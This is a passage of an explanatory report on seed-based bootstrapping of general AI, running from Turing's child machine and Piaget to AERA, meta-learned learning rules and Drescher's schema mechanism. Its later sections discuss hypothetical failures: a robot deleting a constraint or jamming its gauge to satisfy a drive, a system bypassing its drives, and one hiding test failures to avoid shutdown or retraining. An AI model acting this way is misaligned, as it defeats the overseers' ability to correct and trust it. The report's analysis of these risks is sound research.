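# Seed-based bootstrapping of general AI: growing knowledge and skills from a minimal starting program

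## What a seed is and where the idea came from

Seed-based bootstrapping is an approach to artificial intelligence in which designers write a small starting program, put it in an environment, and leave it to learn most of what it will ever know. The starting program, called the seed, is everything the system has before its first experience: its architecture (its parts and how they connect), its learning rules, its drives (top-level goals from which it derives smaller ones), and any knowledge the designers wrote in. Researchers who work this way hope to reach general intelligence, the ability to learn many unrelated tasks, without programming each one.

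Designers might give a small wheeled robot in a workshop four movements (roll forward, turn left, turn right, close the gripper), a camera, a battery gauge, and one drive, which is to keep the battery above half full. They would also give it a rule for comparing what it senses before and after each movement and using those comparisons to make predictions. They would not tell it what a wall is, or that the metal plate in the corner charges batteries. Once it learned that the gauge rises on the plate, getting to the plate would become a goal, and so would moving any box in the way.

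Bootstrapping means using what has already been learned to make further learning possible. The robot might first learn that turning left slides the picture to the right. It can then use this to keep an object in the middle of the picture while rolling towards it. It has to be able to reach objects before it can find out which ones move when pushed. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, argues in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (2020) that a learner's first knowledge of any new situation will be partial and very likely partly wrong, so the learner has to use older knowledge to improve it.

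Even this robot favours some conclusions before it has any data. Its rule compares the moments just before and just after a movement, so it will pick up immediate effects easily and miss effects that arrive a minute later. Anything in the starting state that biases a learner in this way is a prior. A prior can be a written fact or, as here, a choice about timing. Every learner needs priors, because past data always fit many different predictions and something has to favour one of them.

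In an empty workshop, the robot will soon run out of things to learn. To keep learning, it needs an open-ended environment, one that keeps offering tasks that are new to it and that it can learn. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines open-endedness precisely for any system that produces a sequence of "artifacts" and any observer trying to predict them. For the robot, the artifacts are the situations the workshop presents. The quantity ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts.

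- The sequence is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer that stops learning at t will keep meeting things it predicts worse.
- The sequence is learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. A longer history makes for better predictions.

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. The empty workshop lacks novelty. A television showing random static is not learnable, because hours of watching don't help the viewer predict what comes next. The definition depends on the observer, so a busy workshop may be open-ended for the robot but offer nothing new to the people who work in it.

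### Turing's child machine

The proposal is almost as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and estimated how long it would take to program one directly. He guessed that the machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

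Turing described an adult mind as the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore suggested programming only a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as it does for a human child. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, try to teach it, change it, and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix.

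Turing had tried teaching a simple machine by reward and punishment. A punishment signal made whatever had just happened less likely to happen again, and a reward signal made it more likely. The machine learned "a few things", but Turing thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Reward and punishment also limit how much a teacher can convey, since the amount of information is, roughly, no more than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess at the words and take a blow for each wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted a separate "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

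Turing left open how much the child machine should contain. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, with definitions and propositions filling most of its store. The second would still be a child machine, but a far bigger seed. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his overall view, and his comparison of a newborn's brain to a notebook expressed a hope rather than a finding about how little the brain contains. Much of the later disagreement about seeds is over whether that hope was right.

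### Piaget and the construction of knowledge

Turing did not explain what happens on the blank sheets, but the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget offered such an account for children. His *Genetic Epistemology* (1968) describes the programme of the same name, which explains scientific knowledge through its history and the psychological origins of the notions behind it. In a later summary, Piaget (1976) writes that knowledge consists of structures the child builds step by step through continuous interaction with the world, rather than being simply copied from the world or unfolding from structures already formed inside the child.

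The units of construction are schemas. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023), a review of AI work in this tradition, describes two processes that change them. In assimilation, the child fits a new experience into an existing schema. When the experience doesn't fit, the child alters the schema or makes a new one, which is called accommodation. Suppose the robot has a schema for rolling up to a wooden block and gripping it. Using that schema on a rubber ball is assimilation. A crate wider than the gripper requires accommodation, and the robot may form a separate schema for pushing.

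For Piaget, a schema was a repeatable sequence of actions with a common meaning. AI researchers usually use the word more narrowly, for a learned unit that links an action in a particular context to its result. Gary Drescher's program of the late 1980s, the best-known implementation, used units of this form.

Piaget also held that development goes through stages. In the sensorimotor stage, up to about age two, infants start from reflexes and repeat actions until these become purposeful, and they come to understand that objects persist out of sight. Symbolic thought develops between two and seven, logical thinking between seven and eleven, and abstract reasoning after that. Few AI systems follow this timetable, but builders who draw on Piaget adopt the principle that later skills are built from earlier ones. Johnston notes that they generally reject the idea that specialised inborn mechanisms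 account for most of development. Some psychologists think infants do have such mechanisms, including ones for objects and number (the "core knowledge" hypothesis). If they are right, Piaget underestimated what infants start with.

### Robots that develop

Around 2000, a group of engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists tried to turn the child machine into a field of robotics. In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2001) start from the usual engineering approach, in which an engineer takes a task, designs a representation for it, then writes and runs a program that uses the representation. Machine learning, as they describe it, only adjusts the parameters of that representation, so the machine can never go beyond it.

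In their alternative, the engineer designs a robot's body and a "developmental program", then switches the robot on. People then raise it by interacting with it in real time. The engineer does not know which tasks the robot's owners will teach it, so the program cannot be specific to a task and must generate its own representations for whatever comes up. Learning also has to be cumulative, since a robot that cannot hold a pen will not learn to write.

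As a reason to expect that one program could serve for many skills, Weng and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers routed the optic nerves of young ferrets into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex gradually developed a representation normally found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to perform visual tasks with it. This is good evidence that the same cortical tissue can organise itself around different senses, but weaker evidence for a small seed, because the cortex a ferret inherits is already elaborate.

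The robot Darwin V learned to recognise objects wherever they appeared in its view. Another robot, SAIL, learned to recognise toys and reach for them. After a person had pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could also steer itself through similar ones. Its human "robot-sitter" let it explore and pressed a "good" or a "bad" button, roughly Turing's arrangement from fifty years earlier. These are real results for a program that wasn't written for toys or corridors, but they are very far from Weng and colleagues' hope of robots that could do any job people can teach them.

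### Thórisson's case against building minds by hand

Thórisson reached the same idea after years of building large systems by hand, including an architecture that let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children and an artificial radio host that learned to avoid interrupting its guests. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) calls this method constructionist because the developer puts in each piece, like a construction worker. In constructivist AI, the system builds its own knowledge and mental structure through interaction. In a short definition on a personal web page, Thórisson writes that such systems "develop from a seed specification".

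The 2009 argument against constructionist AI has two parts. First, hand labour limits how large and complex an architecture can get. Second, hand-built architectures are rigid. Developers fix each module's inputs and outputs, so no learning process can then rework the whole, yet attention, learning and analogy-making have to work across every part of a mind. After a decade of use, Thórisson's own method for assembling modules could scale to systems of millions of lines of code, but its gain over standard methods was still "at best linear".

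By 2017 Thórisson had added the argument that a system designed around one test problem is unlikely to be general. If engineers take speed chess as their example of intelligent behaviour and build a system that plays it well, their design meets the requirements of chess. Backgammon has other requirements, which the engineers didn't consider, and each further task adds more, so the chance that the design happens to meet them all shrinks towards zero. A general system would have to examine an unfamiliar task, decide which inputs matter, set subgoals and devise a method by itself, as the engineers did for chess.

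This seems right about chess programs, and their history supports it. But Thórisson counts too much as hand construction. In an interview published by Muehlhauser (2014) as *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, he placed every existing approach to AI on the constructionist side, including the "sub-symbolic" ones, which include neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of numerical connection strengths). The specific complaints about neural networks date from 2017: a network can learn only a single task, it forgets old tasks when taught new ones, and engineers must switch off its learning before release.

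The first of these is no longer true. Single networks trained on large bodies of text can now translate, write programs and answer questions on subjects they were not designed for, without anyone having coded those abilities by hand. The complaint that learning stops at release is also weaker now. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places self-modifying agents and language models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones. In *The Future of AI Research*, however, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) still held that human-level intelligence requires a new kind of system.

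Even if hand construction cannot produce generality, it does not follow that growth from a small seed can. Thórisson's group built a system called AERA to show that such growth could, at least for one demanding task.

### Two meanings of "seed AI"

People use the phrase "seed AI" in two senses. This report is about a learner that grows its knowledge and skills from a small start. According to the entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, coined the phrase for a program that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Yampolskiy (2015) discusses this second sense as a branch of self-improving software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, and asks what limits computation places on the process.

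The two kinds of seed are easy to confuse because both start with modest abilities and improve, but Yudkowsky's may be a very large piece of work, whereas the workshop robot's is supposed to be small. Yudkowsky thought that rewriting its own code would help a program only once it already had some general intelligence to apply to the task. Until then, human programmers would make most of the improvements.

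Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a fixed improver adds to a growing stock of knowledge, as humans have done by greatly expanding their culture while their brains stayed essentially the same. In strong self-improvement, the additions also make the improver better at improving. Our robot can learn about plates, boxes and doors for years without changing its learning rule, and that would be growth from a seed without rewriting source code.

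The two senses overlap when a learner starts to change how it learns. When Muehlhauser asked how constructivist AI relates to seed AI, Thórisson accepted the label, along with "developmental AI", and said that a system cannot bootstrap itself in truly new situations unless it can inspect and program itself. Thórisson would still protect some core principles from revision, because otherwise nobody could predict how the system would develop. In 1950, Turing considered a similar puzzle, asking how a machine's rules could change if they already describe everything it will do. Turing answered that the permanent rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser rules with "only an ephemeral validity".

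### Reinforcement learning, world models and pretraining

Reinforcement learning is the modern form of Turing's rewards and punishments. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect as much reward as it can over time. Usually it maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot's designers could express its drive as a reward of 1 for every minute the battery stays above half.

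A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. If the robot can predict what its camera would show after a left turn, and then after rolling forward from there, it can compare routes to the charging plate without moving. Reinforcement learning can also work without a world model, by learning directly which actions tend to bring reward, but this typically takes many more trials.

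Pretraining means training a system on a large body of data, usually made by people, before it starts learning from its own experience. A language model learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text, and engineers then train it further for particular uses. A system that learns from scratch has no human examples or pretrained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it still starts with an architecture and a learning rule. If engineers install a pretrained network in the workshop robot, the network is part of the robot's seed, because the robot has it before its first experience. That seed would be enormous, and most of it would be produced by training rather than written by people.

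## What designers put into the seed

A hand-written seed can be tiny compared with a pretrained network, but it can't be empty. The team behind AERA wants to write as little code by hand as possible, but acknowledges in OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* that a system needs some innate knowledge before it can begin to interact with the world. S1, an AERA prototype, watched two people hold an interview in a simulated video call and then took over either role. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes S1's seed, which is a good guide to what any seed must contain.

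### The parts, and what fails without them

A learner needs sensors to supply data and some primitive actions, which it can perform without having learned them. A robot with a camera but no motors could learn a good deal by watching, but it would have trouble telling causes from coincidences, because it could never change one thing and see what follows. In its first experiment, S1 had four commands: move hand, grab, release and point at. Nivel and colleagues also want every motor to report the command it carried out, which may differ from the one it received. If one of the workshop robot's wheels jams and nothing reports it, the robot may conclude that rolling forward has stopped working everywhere.

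Sensor readings have to reach the learning rule as variables, quantities it can store and compare. S1's designers chose object type, colour, the actor's role (interviewer or interviewee) and speech. Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, writes V for all the variables in a world, Vₒ for those an agent can observe and Vₘ for those it can manipulate, and assumes that Vₒ is vastly smaller than V. Goals have to refer to variables too, because the agent checks whether it has reached a goal by comparing it with measurements. If the robot's battery gauge lights a lamp on its back but never passes a number to the learning rule, the robot can't tell whether it is satisfying its drive to stay above half charge, and no experience will count as success or failure.

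Without a learning rule, the robot is an ordinary program whose performance never changes. The rule also limits which regularities the system can find. AERA's rule treats earlier events as possible causes of later ones, and in 2013 it could relate quantities only through linear formulas of the form y = ax + b. Such formulas can describe the distance a robot covers at a steady speed, but not the full swing of a lamp on a cord.

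Drives give the system goals to pursue using its predictions. A robot without a drive could learn that the plate raises the gauge, but it would have no reason to go to the plate and nothing from which to derive subgoals. S1 had only a few drives, such as "pleasing the interviewer", which its designers made measurable by defining it as the interviewer saying "thank you" or asking a new question.

S1 also started with models of its own commands, which predicted how "move hand" changes the hand's position and how "grab" attaches an object to the hand. A robot with four movements could start without such models, acting at random and watching what happens. In a robot with hundreds of joints to coordinate, most random movements achieve nothing, so it might take a very long time to learn anything useful.

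The last part is control over attention and learning. A learner with limited computing power that treats every input alike may be studying flickering lights when it should be avoiding a wall. Nivel and colleagues therefore require learning, planning and attention to run at the same time. AERA ranks inputs by their usefulness to its existing models, but this alone would leave anything really new at the bottom. Its designers added a default rating for inputs that match no model, so that the system can still learn from them when it has resources to spare.

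S1 also relied on a Microsoft speech recogniser to turn sound into words and on another program to pick out pitch and pauses. In the second experiment, a filter let through only 100 allowed words because the recogniser produced so many false ones. Nivel and colleagues treat such devices as part of the environment that the system has to control, which makes the seed appear smaller. But the recogniser and the years of engineering behind it belong to the seed, just as a pretrained network would. Any claim that a seed is small depends on how much processing the sensors already do.

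### Which phenomena a seed can reach

In the 2020 paper on seed-programmed learning, Thórisson proposes two conditions under which a properly built learner could apply its learning to any phenomenon in any domain. The seed must refer to observable variables at "birth", and a new phenomenon must share at least one observable or inferred feature with what the learner already knows. An inferred feature is one the system works out without sensing it directly, as our robot might conclude that a box is heavy because it moves slowly when pushed.

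The 2021 paper defines a phenomenon Φ as any useful grouping of variables and the relations between them. Let V(Φ) be the variables in the phenomenon, and K the observables and inferred features that appear in what the system already knows. The second condition is that V(Φ) ∩ K is not empty. At the start, K contains only what the designers put there, so the seed has to supply the first overlap.

Suppose someone installs a ramp in the workshop. The robot has never been on a slope, but its seed has variables for the camera picture and the battery charge, and the robot already knows how both change when it rolls along a flat floor. On the ramp, the picture tilts and the battery drains faster than the robot predicted. Both conditions hold, and the failed predictions show where the old model needs correcting.

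A leak of colourless gas, by contrast, may change nothing that the camera, the gauge or the wheels register. V(Φ) and K then have no member in common, and years of experience won't help the robot detect the leak. Its owners could make the leak detectable by installing a gas alarm with a red lamp. The robot could then learn when the lamp comes on and perhaps infer an unseen cause, much as people learned about radio waves from instruments that made their effects visible.

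The conditions rule out some phenomena, but they don't reliably predict what a system will learn. For example, a robot might watch a display that shows a new number every minute, computed by a strong cipher from a secret key. The robot can see the display and has seen the digits before, and the sequence follows an exact rule, so both conditions hold. Yet no practical learner would discover the rule. Thórisson's hypothesis allows for some of this because, according to the 2021 paper, a general learner need not be equally efficient everywhere. That allowance also means that the conditions alone determine very little. A camera overlaps with almost everything visible, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the learning rule and in the system's control over it.

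### Observation, action and control

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current AI systems don't really learn for themselves, because engineers choose the data, write the training recipes and decide when each kind of training stops. They propose a learner that would take over this work with three components, called Systems A, B and M. The design is a blueprint that nobody has built in full.

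System A learns from observation. A task generator G turns each piece of data x into an input u and a target y. For a video, u might be the frames so far and y the next frame. System A then looks for the parameters θ that make its average error smallest:

θ* = arg min E[L(f(u; θ), y)], where (u, y) = G(x) and x comes from a data source D

Here f is the function being learned and L measures its error. This method handles huge amounts of data well and can find abstract patterns in it. But people usually have to supply both D and G, and the formula doesn't specify which data to collect next. Learning by observation also makes it hard to separate causes from correlations.

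System B learns from action, by ordinary reinforcement learning. It can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it often needs an enormous number of trials. Even with only four movements, the workshop robot has about a million (4¹⁰) possible sequences of ten. Dupoux and colleagues put the degrees of freedom in robotics and animation at roughly 200 to 300, and the space of possible actions grows exponentially with that number.

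Each system can make up for much of what the other lacks. System A can reduce a camera picture to a few useful features, predict the results of actions before System B tries them, and supply its prediction errors as a reward for exploring. For example, an agent called CURL learned compact descriptions of Atari game screens, then learned to play about as well as an agent that had hand-coded descriptions of the game. System B can collect better data for System A. If the robot can't tell whether a box is open at the back, it can drive round and look.

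Imitation shows why a fixed order of training isn't enough. A robot that watches a person shove a crate with one foot has to work out what changed, find a movement of its own body that would have the same effect, try it, and probably watch again. Robot builders often avoid this problem by having people control the robot remotely, so that the recorded actions already fit its body. Relying on human operators limits how fast anyone can add new skills.

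System M does the switching. It receives a small set of summary signals sᵐ and chooses a control action aᵐ according to a policy π(aᵐ | sᵐ), without handling the pictures or motor commands themselves. The signals may describe the state of the learner's knowledge (errors, uncertainty, novelty), the state of its body (energy, damage), or patterns in the world that matter to its kind, such as a face looking straight at it. The control actions connect and disconnect parts of the learner. When our robot's battery runs low, System M could end exploration and hand over to the policy that finds the plate. While the robot charges, System M could cut off the motors and feed stored experiences to both learners, much as animals replay experiences in sleep.

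For today's language models, engineers do System M's job. They run a long phase of next-word prediction, which is System A's kind of learning, and then a separate phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is System B's.

Dupoux and colleagues want System M, the controller, to be fixed from birth. They argue that a fixed controller can still make it possible to learn new ways of learning, as people do at school. It could respond to pointing, eye contact or a commanding tone of voice by sending whatever the teacher is showing to System A or B. That seems plausible for being taught a fact or a skill. It's less clear that a fixed controller could adopt a better study method, because the controller itself would need to improve.

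### Selecting a seed over whole lifetimes

These three systems are hard to start. System A needs data that System B collects through action, but System B needs System A's features and predictions to act sensibly. System M uses the errors and uncertainties of both to steer them, but these signals are unreliable until both systems have learned something. A designer who wrote each part separately would have to guess starting values that happen to work together.

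Animals inherit starting values that work, and Dupoux and colleagues propose to find them for machines by a similar process. A parameter set φ plays the part of the genome. It specifies the newborn system completely, and the designers look for the φ that gives the best lives:

minimise over φ: 𝓛(A₀, …, A_K; B₀, …, B_K)

where (A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

and (Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

Init builds Systems A, B and M from φ. In the inner loop, which is a single life, A and B change step by step as they interact with the environment Env, while M directs the process and stays the same. After K steps the life ends and 𝓛 scores it. The outer loop then adjusts φ to lower the score and begins again. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because one optimisation runs inside another.

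Researchers already run a slow version of the outer loop when they try out designs and publish the ones that work. Turing's experimenter would have done the same with child machines. In the automatic version, according to Dupoux and colleagues, people would write only the scoring function and the environments, though someone would also have to decide what kinds of system φ can describe.

The big problem is the amount of computation, because each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points of its own, or at least about 10¹² learning steps in total. If our robot needed a year to grow up, a million lives would take a million robot-years. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on each of a thousand machines would still need a year, and it would have to be realistic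 enough for the results to carry over to a real workshop.

They suggest starting with simple, predictable environments and gradually making them more varied, so that the three systems can improve together. They also want inner-loop learners that need less data and computing. Both would help, but the search would still have to run the inner loop many times. Researchers have made searches like this practical by giving the learners much shorter or simpler lifetimes and by writing parts of the seed by hand.

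### Learning rules found by search

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, searched for complete machine-learning programs. Each program had three functions. Setup puts starting values into a small memory, Predict takes an example and returns an answer, and Learn uses the correct answer to change the memory. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations of about high-school level, without derivatives or anything specific to machine learning. The search kept a population of programs. In each cycle it picked a few at random, copied the best of them, usually with a random change, and removed the oldest program in the population.

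Good programs are extremely rare. Real and colleagues tried random search on linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, and found about one acceptable program in ten million, even after limiting the search to the necessary operations and fixing the length of the programs. Evolutionary search was about five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

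In one experiment, Real and colleagues generated data from a hidden neural network with random connection strengths. When they scored programs on a single task of this kind, the winning program had the hidden network's strengths written into its code, so it had nothing left to learn. When they used 100 tasks, each with different strengths, no fixed set of numbers could solve them all, and the search found backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each connection in a network contributed to an error. The result is impressive, but the program's length was again fixed in advance, and the search could use only the operations such a network needs. If the environments in an outer loop pose the same problem in every life, the search can likewise store the answer in the seed, and the newborn system may never have to learn it.

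The main experiment gave the search less help. The search began with empty programs, ran on 10,000 parallel processes, and looked for programs that could tell two classes of small images apart. In 13 of 20 runs, it found one that beat a hand-designed two-layer neural network. Real and colleagues then took the best program to the full-sized images of the CIFAR-10 collection and tuned its constants. They gave the hand-designed methods as much computing as they had used to find and tune the evolved program. The evolved program classified 84.06% of the images correctly, against 82.22% for the neural network and 77.65% for logistic regression, a simple linear method. It also beat both on three other image collections.

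The list of operations had no loops, and programs processed one example at a time. As a result, they could not use convolution or batch normalisation (which works on groups of examples), though the best image classifiers of the time relied on both. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their search space still reflected human bias. The search was feasible because each program's "lifetime" was so short that a single processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

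A reinforcement learning agent needs a longer life, because it has to act before it has anything to learn from. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for a learning rule that used only toy environments. The rule also worked, to a degree, on Atari video games. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger search in *Nature*. Their learning rule was a neural network, called the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent should change.

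The meta-network started with random values, so its first updates to the agents were random too. Hundreds of agents learned in parallel with the same rule, each in its own environment. The researchers estimated how well the agents were doing and calculated a meta-gradient, which shows how to change every number in the meta-network so that agents will do better. This is a great advantage over evolution, where a score at the end of a life measures only how good the rule was.

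The search used 57 Atari games to produce the first rule, Disco57. Oh and colleagues then used this rule to train new agents in ProcGen and DMLab-30, two families of environments that the search had not used. Adding those families to the search produced a second rule, Disco103, and they tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or came close to the best existing ones, and they improved as the search used more, and more varied, environments. The agents also made some predictions whose meaning the researchers had not defined in advance, and these carried information about coming events, such as large rewards.

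This is good evidence that a machine can find the learning-rule part of a seed, and that the rule can work in environments other than those used to find it. It is much weaker evidence for the full proposal of Dupoux and colleagues, because people still chose the agents' basic design, the environments and the rewards, and also invented the meta-gradient. It is also hard to say which search method is best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain of a severe lack of comparisons between them.

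| System | What people supply | What learning or search has to find |
|---|---|---|
| S1, first experiment (Nivel and colleagues) | Four commands and models of their effects; variables for objects, colours, roles and speech; a few top-level goals; AERA's learning rule; a speech recogniser | How to play either role in the interview |
| AutoML-Zero, main experiment (Real and colleagues) | 65 operations, a small memory, three empty functions, labelled images, evolutionary search | A model, its starting values and its learning rule |
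| Disco57 (Oh and colleagues) | The agents' basic design, 57 games with rewards, a random meta-network, the meta-gradient method | A reinforcement learning rule |
| Systems A, B and M (Dupoux and colleagues), not yet built | A scoring function, environments, the kinds of system φ can describe | The newborn state of A and B, and all of M |

### Drives that the system may not rewrite

People supply the goals in every row of the table, and AERA's designers want theirs to stay in place. AERA constantly adds and deletes parts of itself as it learns, but Nivel and colleagues don't let it rewrite how its motivations are managed. They argue that it might otherwise get around the constraints they imposed.

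Suppose the workshop robot has a drive to keep its battery above half and a constraint against pushing people aside, and a person often stands between it and the charging plate. If the robot could edit both rules, it could keep itself charged by deleting the constraint and pushing people aside. The designers have few other means of control, because nobody can operate an AERA system directly. It accepts only indirect instruction, which it has to judge against what it already knows, as a person would.

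When an AERA system runs short of computing power, it or a second system supervising it may lower the priority of some drives, which delays or cancels the subgoals that come from them. This is sensible, because an overloaded controller has to drop something. But a drive that always comes last has little effect on behaviour, even if it is protected from change. S1's designers had built this kind of self-control but did not use it in the demonstration, so the experiments with S1 can't show whether it is safe.

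Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also worked on AERA, has long pursued a less restricted design. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he calls for an initial learning algorithm that can change its own code in any computable way, including the code that makes the changes. A surrounding framework keeps only useful changes. In a version from the 1990s, changes counted as useful if the system went on collecting reward faster. Schmidhuber and AERA's designers both fix a standard of improvement, which any self-improving system needs, and they differ mainly in how much else they fix.

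### Why a fixed drive may not be enough

Fixing a drive in the seed does not determine what the system will come to want. One reason is that a drive has to refer to something measurable, which is rarely exactly what the designers care about. S1's drive to please the interviewer is satisfied by the words "thank you", which people also say to cut a conversation short. Our robot's drive refers to a gauge, so the robot could satisfy it by learning to jam the gauge at full.

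The other reason is that a learner acts on what it has come to expect and value, which depends on its history as well as its reward. The robot may spend years heading for the metal plate because the plate charges its battery. If it has learned to value being on the plate, it may keep going there for some time after an electrician disconnects the plate. The robot has acquired a goal that no longer serves its drive, even though the drive hasn't changed. Simple cases like this correct themselves as the battery runs down, but a capable system could do a lot of damage first.

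Dupoux and colleagues give a biological version of this warning, about what they call "alignment hacking". Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but animals mostly follow internal signals that lead them to pursue things like play and exploration, which tended to go along with it. When the environment changes, these signals can lead to addiction or self-harm. Artificial learners that rely on similar signals could go wrong the same way.

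The two-level search adds another gap between what the designers intend and the goals the system learns. The designers write 𝓛, the search finds a φ that scores well on it, φ sets the signals that the newborn system responds to, and the system learns goals from those signals. The designers' intention can get lost at any of these steps, and 𝓛 measures only how lives turned out in the simulated environments.

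Dupoux and colleagues also expect a trade-off between adaptability and control, since a system with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended objectives. They suggest auditing System M and ensuring that people can intervene in it. A fixed controller has an advantage here because it would be much smaller than the networks it directs, and an inspection would stay valid for the system's whole life. But inspecting it would reveal only when the system explores and what it attends to, not the goals that Systems A and B had learned.

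### Testing a system as it grows

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, accept much of this objection. In their design, too, the system can't delete its drives, but they admit that it might bypass them, for example by modifying its own hardware, and that no amount of careful programming could prevent this. They also doubt that designers are wise enough to write a flawless goal. They therefore distrust the main alternative, in which a system changes itself only after proving that the change serves its original goal, because such a system might perfectly pursue a flawed one.

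The designers would rely on education. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) describes the very small changes their systems make to themselves. Each change is a tentative addition that can be undone. The system tests it against experience, brings it in slowly if it holds up, and drops it if it fails. Since the system grows gradually from a seed, its teachers can watch it while it is still weak and its mistakes do little harm. They teach it something, test what it has understood, then decide whether to go on, teach the same thing again, or return to the design.

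Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber want a "test theory" that would go beyond behaviour and measure whether a system understands its drives and constraints, and whether it has come to value them. Even if the robot had never pushed anyone, a tester would want to know whether it can predict that a new shortcut would involve pushing someone, and whether it rejects the shortcut for that reason. In slides from a talk, Steunebrink (2017) warned that researchers who look only at the finished system will end up in a "symptom-fighting scramble for control".

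This answers the objection better than locking the drives does, because it deals with the goals the system has learned. However, it was mostly a plan. In 2016 Steunebrink and colleagues were still working towards the test theory, and Steunebrink told Kumar that a lot of work remained on teaching and testing methods. The plan also requires people to spend long hours teaching the system, which takes more labor than training on stored data.

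It also assumes that a system's answers reveal what it values. A robot that can plan may work out that failing a test leads to being switched off or retrained, which would give it a reason to hide its failures. Kumar's article lists this problem among the topics of a workshop in the same research programme. Deception is less of a risk in early tests, because a young system can't yet plan well enough to deceive anyone, but teachers also learn least from these tests about what the system will be like later. And since the system goes on learning after it leaves the laboratory, someone would have to keep testing it for as long as it learns.

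## How Drescher's schema mechanism learns about objects from simple actions

Gary Drescher built a learning system at MIT in the 1980s to model how infants come to understand their surroundings. People can read what the system stores, which makes it easier to find out what it has learned. *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* (Drescher, 1980) sketched a "schema mechanism" inspired by Piaget, along with a hypothetical scenario of its development. The working program came with *Made-up minds* (Drescher, 1989), a doctoral thesis published as a book in 1991. Ramstad later rebuilt most of the program on an ordinary workstation and ran it twenty times for *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993).

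### The simulated infant

The program controls a body with one hand and one eye. Its world is a flat 7-by-7 grid of squares, which the eye views from above. The hand can reach the nine squares in front of the body. The eye can point in nine directions and sees a 5-by-5 window of squares. The world contains two movable objects, one of which is always out of reach. About every 200 steps, the objects move by themselves to the next of their four resting places.

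The seed contains ten actions. Four move the hand by one square, four shift the gaze by one square, and two close and open the hand. It also contains 141 sensory items, each either on or off. Nine items give the position of the hand, nine give the direction of the gaze, and 25 show whether each square of the window contains something. Another 80 give visual details, but only for the five squares at the window's centre. The last 18 cover touch, texture, taste, and whether the hand is closed or holding something.

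The program receives these items only as numbers. It has no information that the hand-position items are related to moving the hand, or about which squares of the window are next to each other. But like S1's speech recogniser, the sensors process some of the input before the program receives it. An item comes on whenever any object is in its square, so Drescher has already separated objects from their background.

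The program stores what it learns as schemas, written context/action/result. For example, "object touching the fingers/close hand/holding something" predicts that closing the hand in that context will lead to holding something. Each schema has a reliability, which is how often the result has followed, with recent trials counting for more. A schema is a prediction rather than an instruction. The program can close its hand at any time, but this schema predicts the result only when an object is touching the fingers. The program starts with ten "bare" schemas, one for each action, with no context or result.

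### Marginal attribution

A context can require each of the 141 items to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. That makes 3¹⁴¹ possible contexts for each action, or about 10⁶⁷, far too many to try. Drescher's method, marginal attribution, first looks for results that follow an action more often than they occur without it, however rare they are. It then looks for the context that makes them reliable. Looking only for results that usually follow an action would miss that closing the hand can catch an object, because it usually catches nothing.

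Holmes and Isbell, in *Schema Learning*, write the test for a new result as a ratio:

P(result | action taken) / P(result | action not taken) > θ, where θ is a threshold greater than 1

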